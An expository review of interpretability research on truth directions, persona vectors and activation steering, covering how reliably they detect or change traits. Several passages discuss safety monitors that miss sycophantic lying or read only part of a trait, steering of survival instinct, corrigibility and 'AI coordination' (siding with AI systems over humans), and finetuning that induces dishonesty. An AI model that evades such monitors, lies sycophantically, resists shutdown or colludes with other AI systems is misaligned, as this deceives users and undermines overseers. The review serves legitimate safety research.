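Research on truth offers the longest record of testing whether a direction measures what its name suggests. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple statements, such as "The city of Beijing is in China", and recorded the activations at the closing full stop. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters. Classifiers trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In these larger models, a difference in means generalised about as well as classifiers trained by optimisation.

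In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were perpendicular in somewhat later layers and aligned after that. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as close association between two words, could explain this. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second is 1 if the city and country are closely associated and −1 if they are not.

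| Statements | True | False | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beijing is in China" / "Beijing is in Peru" | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| "Beijing is not in Peru" / "Beijing is not in China" | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) |

The two differences are perpendicular, as in the middle stage. They would point in nearly opposite directions if association dominated, and nearly align if truth did. Averaging them gives (2, 0), which has only a truth component. This is the same remedy as balancing the answer letters, and training on statements together with their negations improved generalisation.

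Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their truth direction only measured how probable a text was. They trained classifiers on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These classifiers did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, particularly where the true statements tended to be improbable, so the truth direction must capture something besides probability. The experiments could not distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

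Later studies found that truth directions depend on where and how researchers look for them. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a classifier at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. From layer 4, classifiers trained on statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, because the false statement got the higher score in nearly every pair. Testing only affirmative statements in these layers would not have revealed the problem, which disappeared in the middle layers.

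The truth directions also depended on the prompt's wording. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the directions became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. The classifiers also transferred poorly to harder tasks. One trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while one trained on the five-city task scored 0.82.

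*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) took such failures as evidence that models have no universal truth direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues object in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that a general direction may exist even if training on one kind of truth does not find it. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, classifiers for five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical, transferred well to one another. But they almost entirely failed (AUROC about 0.55) to detect sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A classifier trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

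For safety monitoring, the failure matters more than the later success, because nobody can be sure that the training data include every kind of lie. Ying and colleagues point out that the combined classifier may have added up several narrower directions, just as a difference in means can average separate directions for refusing drug questions and hacking questions. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model has one general truth feature.

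They also found that ordinary cosine similarity between two classifiers' directions accounted for 56% of the variation in how well one classifier worked on the other's data. A cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary accounted for 98%. This weighted cosine equals the correlation, across the test texts, between the activations' projections onto the two directions, so it compares what the directions measure in practice. Two vectors with a low ordinary cosine may therefore still give similar readings.

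### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the construction of vectors for character traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions meant to elicit it. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions. A judge model then scores each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that do not show the intended behaviour. They average each remaining answer's activations over all its tokens, and the persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

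This removes the answer letter as a confound but introduces others, because an evil answer and a harmless one may also differ in tone, length and vocabulary. The model must also be able to act out the trait, or too few answers will pass the filter to compute a vector. Even so, the procedure is easy to repeat for new traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53.

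Chen and colleagues took the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and projected it onto a persona vector. The projection predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. They also measured how far finetuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, had moved the model's activations along a persona vector. This shift correlated strongly with how much the finetuned model showed the trait. They proposed projecting training data onto the vectors before finetuning, to flag datasets that might give a model an unwanted trait.

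*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tests the last two ideas on a harder case, finetuning Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. When the training questions were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The finetuned models' activations also moved along the persona vectors, especially those for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and they moved further as the errors got worse. Projections onto the same three vectors also rose when the training data was run through the original model.

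The projections distinguished false data from true data, but they did not show which of two false datasets would cause more misalignment. For each of 12 recent events, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two datasets asserting the same false outcome. The first came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood without admitting that it was false, and the second described a coherent world in which it was true. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, yet both had similar projections on all eight persona vectors, including the one for evil.

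A different reading, taken with a truth classifier, did track the harm. It measured how much more strongly the finetuned model still represented the true outcome than the false one. Among models trained on the first kind of dataset, this measure had a correlation of 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers on one set of test questions, excluding an outlier about Pluto. But it can only be taken after finetuning, so it can't be used to screen data beforehand.

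Persona vectors can also be used to trace a trait back through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for four traits at 17 points in the initial training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of that training. The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final vectors for the same traits. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it still means an angle of more than 70 degrees. Some of the difference may come from the texts, since the model wrote its own examples at each point.

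*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by running the same texts through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. The main directions along which the characters in these texts differed were nearly identical in the two versions. This is better evidence that chat models inherit such directions from their base models, although some of the similarity may come from the wording of the texts, which was the same for both.

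### Monitoring conversations

Lu and colleagues also used projection to monitor whether chatbots stay in character. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the models' default behaviour to get what they call the Assistant Axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, projections stayed near the default when the topic was coding or writing, but fell well below it when users described emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

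Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection is a warning sign by giving the models 2,750 different opening turns and following each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The lower the projection during the opening turn, the more often the models tended to give harmful answers. The strength of the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the default end very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, the outcome depended on the role. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon was more harmful. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its usual character better than it measures which character the model has taken on.

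It is also unclear how much the projection adds to what the text of the conversation already shows. A statistical model that used only the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's projection. A fair test of the monitor would compare it with a classifier that predicts harm directly from the same messages.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, measured altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B as it played economic games, such as deciding how much of $100 to give away. Instructions to be altruistic raised the projection onto an altruism vector, but instructions to be selfish gave about the same projections as no instructions. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. If the directions differ, a low projection onto the altruism vector shows only that altruism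 is absent, and a monitor for selfishness would need its own vector. Their evaluation is somewhat circular, because the same judge model selected the examples used to build the vector and rated the answers that they compared with the projections.

### Readable information may not be used

These readings can show that activations carry information about a property, which is the first of Harding's criteria, but not that the model uses that information, which is the second. The residual stream carries a great deal of information about a text, and a classifier with thousands of inputs can pick out whatever predicts its labels, even if the model doesn't use it. In the three-coordinate example, if later layers ignored the topic coordinate, a researcher could still read the topic perfectly, but changing that coordinate would not affect the model's answers.

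Marks and Tegmark found that two directions could separate true statements from false ones about equally well but have very different effects on a model's answers. They computed both directions from the same statements about cities, one with logistic regression, a standard classifier, and the other as a difference in means. They then added each direction to a 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false statements and checked whether the model labelled the statements true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13, and the difference in means scored 0.77.

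Ying and colleagues report a similar gap for their general truth direction. In a smaller Llama model, shifting activations along most of the narrower directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring but not for steering. The test used only factual questions, which favours directions computed from factual statements.

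A standard check on such readings is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. It tests whether a classifier has found information in the activations or has only memorised its training examples. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of classifier to predict it. The classifier can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it does almost as well on this task as on the real one, its success on the real one is weak evidence about the model. For a difference in means, the comparable standard check is to shuffle the examples' labels and recompute the vector.

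Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether the model uses the information, which a control task does not. The researcher trains a linear classifier for a property, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats this until no linear classifier can find the property. If this changes the model's predictions more than removing the same number of random directions does, the model probably relied on the removed information.

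None of the studies above fully applies either check to its readings, though several come close. Marks and Tegmark's classifiers for probable text rule out one alternative explanation but don't test for memorisation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels, but only for steering. Ying and colleagues removed truth directions with the same repeated procedure as amnesic probing, but then trained new classifiers on the edited activations instead of checking how the model's answers changed. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers.

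In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) come closest to testing whether a model uses a persona vector. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic and with instructions not to be, and measured how much the instructions changed its preference for sycophantic answers. They then replaced parts of the layer 20 activations in the sycophantic run with the corresponding parts from the other run. Unlike setting a projection to zero, this uses values that the model produced.

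| Part of the activation replaced | Share of the instructions' effect removed |
|---|---|
| Component along the sycophancy vector | 30% |
| Everything except that component | 49% |
| Whole activation | 81% |

Replacing the component along the vector, one dimension out of thousands, removes almost a third of the difference, but most of the difference remains. A monitor that reads only this projection could therefore miss sycophancy that the model produces through the rest of its activations. Refusal in the same model was much more concentrated. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled connections in earlier layers that help produce the refusal component, and the model stopped favouring refusal on harmful prompts. Restoring only that component at layer 15 recovered 94% of the lost preference for refusal.

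## Adding a vector and measuring behaviour

Adding a vector to a model's activations can partly show whether the model uses the information the vector represents. Measuring a projection can't show this, because it doesn't change the model's computation. If the model answers differently with the vector added, something in the vector caused the difference, but it is hard to identify what.

### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

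Panickssery and colleagues steered the two Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours, including survival instinct and "AI coordination" (siding with other AI systems over humans). For each behaviour, the model answered 50 held-out multiple-choice questions, and its score was the average probability it gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The models also answered open-ended questions, most of them held-out items with the options removed, and GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the scores for coefficients of −1, 0 and +1 at layer 13.

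| Behaviour | 13B, multiple choice | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20, 0.22, 0.39 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45, 0.57, 0.83 | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42, 0.54, 0.78 | 0.39, 0.81, 0.90 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44, 0.49, 0.66 | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28, 0.35, 0.63 | 0.27, 0.34, 0.62 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
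| Sycophancy | 0.56, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56, 0.78, 0.86 | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

Most scores rise with the coefficient, as expected. The clearest exception in the multiple-choice tests is the sycophancy score, which falls whether the researchers add the vector or subtract it. With 50 questions and no error bars, the drop from 0.63 to 0.60 could be noise, but there is no sign that adding the vector made either model choose more sycophantic answers.

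In free answers, sycophancy rises as intended but refusal barely changes, even though the same refusal vector more than doubled the probability that the same 7B model would choose a refusal from a list. At these coefficients, GPT-4's ratings don't go up and down with the vector for refusal, or for AI coordination, which rises whether its vector is added or subtracted. Panickssery and colleagues write that the ratings did so for all seven behaviours. Larger coefficients may have more effect. When asked about its favourite planet, the 7B model said it had no personal preferences with the refusal vector added at a coefficient of 2, and named Earth at −2.

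If a vector changes which option a model picks in a multiple-choice quiz but not how it answers in its own words, the vector may mostly carry something specific to the quiz. Later experiments test this directly by re-encoding the answers.

The survival instinct vector also has a misleading name. GPT-4 was instructed to award 10 points for being comfortable with shutdown, and in the system prompt meant to encourage the behaviour, the model was told that it did not care about survival. Adding the vector therefore makes the model more willing to be switched off, the opposite of what the name suggests.

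Two further results suggest that these vectors capture something that isn't specific to one model or prompt. A system prompt asking for corrigibility raised the 13B model's score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93. Vectors from the base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. This transfer is better evidence of a shared representation than the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors, because a shared answer-letter component could raise the cosine similarity but not the behaviour score on test questions with balanced letters.

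### Inputs that steer backwards

A steering vector can raise the average while moving many individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for this in 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets came from a large collection of questions written by language models, covering personas, political and ethical views, and risky behaviours. The researchers balanced the answer letters, and the words "Yes" and "No" where those were the options.

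They scored each question by its logit difference, which is the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. At 0 the model gives both answers the same probability, and at 1 it prefers the behavioural answer by about 73% to 27%. They measured this difference at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the steerability. With only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, the slope is the score at 1 minus the score at −1, divided by 2, as in this invented example.

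| Question | Coefficient −1 | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient +1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The average effect can look like a success even when steering backfires on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found similar cases in several datasets, where the vector pushed almost half of the inputs away from the behaviour. Corrigibility was one of the better datasets, and most of its inputs had similarly high steerability. The myopic reward inputs formed two clusters that responded differently. In some datasets with this pattern, steering moved one of the clusters away from the behaviour.

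How well a vector worked on an input depended partly on the position of the target answer. The corrigibility vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B, while a vector for an AI's self-awareness worked better when the target answer was A. Vectors also tended to work better when the target answer was "Yes". Such factors explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets and little of it in others.

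These biases are surprising because the researchers had balanced the answers between A and B. Balancing cancels the letter component only approximately, so some of it may remain in the vector. Suppose the behaviour component raises the logit difference by 1, and the remaining letter component favours B by 1.5. Steerability is then 2.5 when B is the behavioural answer and −0.5 when A is. The average is still 1, but steering lowers the logit difference on questions where A is the behavioural answer. Alternatively, the vector may contain no letter component, with later layers responding to it differently depending on which letter marks the behavioural answer. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

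Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under one prompt and applied them under another, such as one in which a user asked for less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt usually kept working, but less strongly on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for safety, where one reason to steer a model is that it has started to behave differently. Steering tended to work on the same datasets in both models, so success depended more on the behaviour and the questions about it than on the model.

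### Agreement between contrast pairs

Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines why some datasets produce much more effective steering vectors than others. It covers 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 contrast pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. The main predictor of effectiveness was agreement, measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

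Disagreement among the pair differences also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all differences in a dataset had the same length, those ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. On that assumption, even in the most steerable datasets, the typical difference pointed roughly 60 degrees away from the vector that researchers add to every input.

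Braun interprets low agreement as a sign that no single direction approximates the behaviour well. But the answer letter could also lower agreement. In the three-coordinate example, the differences (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2) have the same behaviour component, and their average contains only that component. Each difference still has a cosine of only 0.71 with the average. A larger letter component would lower the cosine further without making the behaviour less coherent.

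Braun's thesis compares seven ways of building contrast pairs, using different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. When the prompts contained instructions but no answer letter, the pairs agreed so closely that ten were enough to fix the vector's direction almost completely, but these vectors steered no better than the others. Within one format, agreement between pairs predicts which behaviours will steer well, but raising agreement by changing the format doesn't improve steering. Some of the extra agreement probably comes from the instruction itself, which influences every pair.

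With every prompt type, steering increased the average logit difference but had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of test questions. Datasets that steered well with one type usually steered well with the rest. Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data can't remove it. But all seven types used the same underlying questions, so ambiguous or badly labelled questions would produce the same pattern. Braun also tested every vector on questions in the original multiple-choice format, which may favour vectors built from that format. Braun acknowledges that the link between agreement and success is a correlation.

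The vectors' effects were much less alike on individual questions, where they often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively. One vector could shift the answer to a question in the intended direction while another shifted it the opposite way, so whether steering backfires on a question depends partly on the vector.

### The dose response

How behaviour changes with the steering coefficient is called the dose response. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to five personas belongs to a broader account, in which a model's behaviour reflects its degree of belief in a concept, such as that it is playing a narcissist. In Bayesian statistics, the odds of a hypothesis are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. On a log scale, the two add. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior odds, while examples of the persona in the prompt supply evidence:

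log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering coefficient, and a measures how strongly the model responds to it. The number b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

Three predictions follow from this account. With the coefficient fixed, the probability of persona-matching answers should follow an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows. With the number of examples fixed, it should follow an S-shaped curve as the coefficient grows. The two influences should also add in log odds, so that steering changes the number of examples needed for the model to adopt the persona by a predictable amount. Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds reach zero, meaning a probability of one half, when the square root of N equals 6 − 2m, where m is the coefficient.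 The model then needs 36 examples without steering, 16 at a coefficient of 1, and 4 at a coefficient of 2.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved largely as predicted, and the fitted formula's tipping points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. This matters for safety because some jailbreaks fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, and a small change in steering or in the number of examples could tip a model that seemed stable into behaving badly.

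The formula held for coefficients between −3 and 3 for three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, but failed when the steering was stronger. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and in another model, Phi-4-mini, it sometimes had no clear effect.

A more serious difficulty is that the derivation implies a given coefficient should shift the log odds by the same amount for every input. Using questions mostly from the same collection, Tan and colleagues found that the shift varies widely and often has the wrong sign. The two results are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages. In the table of four invented questions, the average logit difference rises by exactly 1 for each unit of the coefficient, although the difference doesn't rise at that rate for any single question and falls for two of them. A smooth average curve is therefore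 weak evidence that the model responds to the vector in the same way on every input.

### From an average effect to a representation

Any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers, so an average effect might not depend on the vector's direction. Raj (2026) checked this in *How Far Can You Steer?* by applying contrastive activation addition to the same seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and coefficient, steering moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by an average of 0.124.

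Raj compared this effect with the effects of three kinds of control vector. The first were random vectors of the same length as the real one. The second were built from the same contrast pairs, but with the labels swapped in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. The third were random vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. All three kinds had average effects close to zero, so disturbance alone can't be the general explanation for the real vector's effect.

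The controls can't rule out the possibility that the vector works through a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour. If most of the corrigible answers begin with "Yes", swapping the labels at random cancels the "Yes" component along with the corrigibility component. The shuffled vector then has no effect and the real one works, whichever component is responsible. Average success therefore shows only that something in the vector, consistently tied to the labels, influences the model's answers in the format tested. Raj likewise says that the effect doesn't make the vector a unique representation of the behaviour.

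Steering that backfires on some inputs is evidence that the researcher has not isolated one feature that acts the same way everywhere. The model may still have such a feature, since a vector contaminated by answer letters could backfire on some questions even if the model has one. Tan and colleagues suggest other explanations for behaviours that steering hardly changes: the dataset may be poor, the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or it may represent what the researcher calls one behaviour as several.

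These explanations lead to different predictions. If answer letters cause the failures, the failures should correlate with the letters, as they partly do. If the dataset mixes several behaviours, the failures should depend on the content of the questions, and a separate vector for each group of questions should work better than a shared one. If the labels are wrong, correcting them should remove the failures. Knowing which inputs backfired is more useful than knowing that, say, 40% did, because the percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

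A vector that never backfires may still reflect a spurious bias. If the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled A, a vector that only made the model more likely to choose A would succeed on every test question.

### Good detectors, weaker controls

The direction that best detects a concept is not necessarily good for producing it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering with them, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of four combinations of model and layer, and built each vector from 144 example texts. Detection meant identifying whether a text contained the concept. For steering, a judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score was their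 harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, while a zero on any of them gave zero.

The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, finetuning came second, and the difference in means did worse than both. Since prompting worked, the models were evidently able to write about these concepts, but adding one fixed vector at one layer didn't reproduce everything that happens in a model when a user asks for one.

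Each vector may also reflect differences in how two models write, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and the model under study wrote those without it. These differences could have made detection look easier, although Wu and colleagues included harder test texts in which GPT-4o-mini used related words in another sense.

Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference in means on both tasks. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the steering result. When they used labelled data to choose and name the autoencoder's directions, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning. The original ranking therefore reflected how researchers had picked the directions as well as what the autoencoder had learned.

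A vector that detects a concept well can suppress that concept when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied the outputs of individual attention heads in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For some heads, the difference in means separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but adding it made the model express the concept less, and subtracting it made the model express the concept more. Unlike in the cases that Tan and colleagues describe, this reversal appears on average across inputs, not only on some of them.

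Torop and colleagues found that adding a reversed vector moved later heads towards their typical state when the concept is absent. They used this shift to decide which vectors to flip, which improved Inference-Time Intervention in 27 of 30 experiments. They present the shift as a symptom of the reversal, not an explanation for it. They found the reversed vectors in head outputs, and we don't yet know whether vectors in the residual stream, where most steering studies work, can behave the same way. But the result shows that a vector's high projection on texts with a concept isn't enough to predict which way adding it will push the model.

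### Side effects and lost capabilities

A vector may change many behaviours besides its target. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards harmful answers, away from hallucination or away from bias. They measured the models on 17 datasets in seven areas, including social behaviour, reasoning and moral judgement. Their side-effect score is the root mean square of the changes outside the target area, so a rise of 10 points on one dataset and a fall of 10 on another give a score of 10 rather than cancelling out.

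The table shows the improvement on the target divided by this side-effect score, for contrastive activation addition (CAA) and a version of the affine edit. For harmfulness, "improvement" means more harmful answers.

| Target | CAA: Gemma, Llama, Qwen | Affine edit: Gemma, Llama, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.00, 0.87, 0.16 | 5.96, 7.72, 9.40 |
| Hallucination | 0.04, 0.77, 0.23 | −0.96, 0.32, 1.16 |
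| Bias | −0.41, 4.14, −0.05 | 2.00, 4.08, 2.09 |

The side-effect score can't be negative, so a negative ratio must mean that steering moved the target the wrong way. CAA made bias slightly worse in two of the three models by this reading, although Siu and colleagues describe a negative ratio as a case where side effects outweigh the improvement. CAA's good ratio in Llama doesn't imply a large benefit, since even the successful methods improved bias by less than 20%, partly because the models already did well on these tests.

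The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between adding and editing, because CAA built its vectors from multiple-choice answers while the affine edit used ordinary prompts. Siu and colleagues also excluded settings that changed the model's output on harmless requests too much. Without that filter, steering towards harmfulness or away from hallucination was at least as effective as with it, but side effects rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled.

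Some side effects were hard to predict. Steering the models away from contradicting a given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering against bias changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated. Reasoning scores changed little. A side effect may arise because the vector contains an unrelated feature or because the model connects the two behaviours. We can't tell which from the change in scores alone.

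In Raj's data, the cosine between two behaviours' vectors only modestly predicted how steering one behaviour changed the other, with a correlation of 0.29. When Raj ignored the signs of both, the size of the cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the change.

Early tests suggested that steering did little harm to general ability. When Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering. The largest fall came from subtracting the hallucination vector, although one might have expected this to help.

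Raj limited capability loss when choosing the steering coefficient. For each model, behaviour and direction of steering, Raj first chose a layer using one set of behavioural questions, then looked for the coefficient with the largest effect that kept losses on three benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks were MMLU, a test of science questions and a test of common sense. Even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to stay within the limit. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions.

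| Allowed loss | Settings with any steering, out of 56 | Settings that passed the new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

The behavioural effects held up on new questions, averaging 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. This suggests that Panickssery and colleagues gained little by choosing the layer on the same 50 questions they reported results on. Most failures in Raj's tests came from the capability limits. At the strictest budget, some may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than a real loss of capability.

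Other abilities got worse even when steering stayed within the limits on three benchmarks. At the 3-point budget, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average, and rose more with stronger steering. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 10 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 settings.

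Raj also had the four models answer open-ended questions at the 3-point budget, and a judge model rated the target behaviour from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could increase or decrease sycophancy. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them, much as in Llama 2 three years earlier. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both made the answers slightly worse. Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to finish its answer, most often when Raj subtracted the refusal vector. This problem would not show up in one-letter answers.

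## Changing the test format to see what the vector carries

A vector that only favours certain answer letters can pass a multiple-choice test that assigns letters to answers in the same way as the contrast pairs. To rule this out, researchers keep the vector fixed and change something that shouldn't matter if the vector carries the concept, such as which letter stands for which answer.

### Taboo, normal and expected

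*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. The researchers showed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of such situations, always with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They computed three differences in means from the activations just before the answer: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected.

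The questions used to build the taboo-to-expected vector always paired "expected" with the letter C. The researchers then relabelled the answers to new questions so that A meant expected, B meant taboo and C meant normal, and added the same vector. It should now raise A relative to B if it carries the meaning, but still raise C relative to A if it carries the letters, even though that now favours "normal" over "expected".

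The table shows both effects for every labelling, averaged over the models and the three vectors. Each effect is a change in log odds, so an effect of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Gao and colleagues first subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length.

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Effect on the old letters | Effect on the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
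| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original labels, steering multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 100. After the relabelling described above, steering still multiplies the odds of the old letter by about 20 but slightly lowers the odds of the intended answer.

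The vectors may still carry some information about meaning, despite the −0.33. In that relabelling, either the intended answer has the letter the vector previously lowered, or the competing answer has the letter it previously raised. A vector that acted only on letters, and left the third letter midway between the other two, would therefore score about −1.5 on meaning rather than −0.33. If the influences of letters and meaning add up, letters account for about 70% of the vectors' effect in this row of the table and about 80% in the next.

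In these tests, A was always on the top line, so the vectors could have been steering the models toward a line rather than a letter. Gao and colleagues shuffled the lines and also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In all four models, the effect depended more on the symbol than on the line. In three of them it also depended more on the symbol than on the meaning, but in Qwen meaning had the larger effect (2.20, against 1.55 for the symbol). New symbols weakened the effect in all four models. In Mistral it was 4.68 with A, B and C, 0.97 with X, Y and Z, and 0.32 with numbers. The vectors therefore mostly steer the models toward particular letters, and Gao and colleagues caution that their result is not evidence that the models have an abstract notion of "third option".

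The unsteered models answered correctly only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, so confusion about the task might explain some of this. But when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model had answered correctly under all six labellings, the letters still had the larger effect on average across the models.

### Which layers and which part of the vector

The letter effect grows with depth. Gao and colleagues built vectors at four depths, scaled them to the same length, and measured changes in probability instead of log odds.

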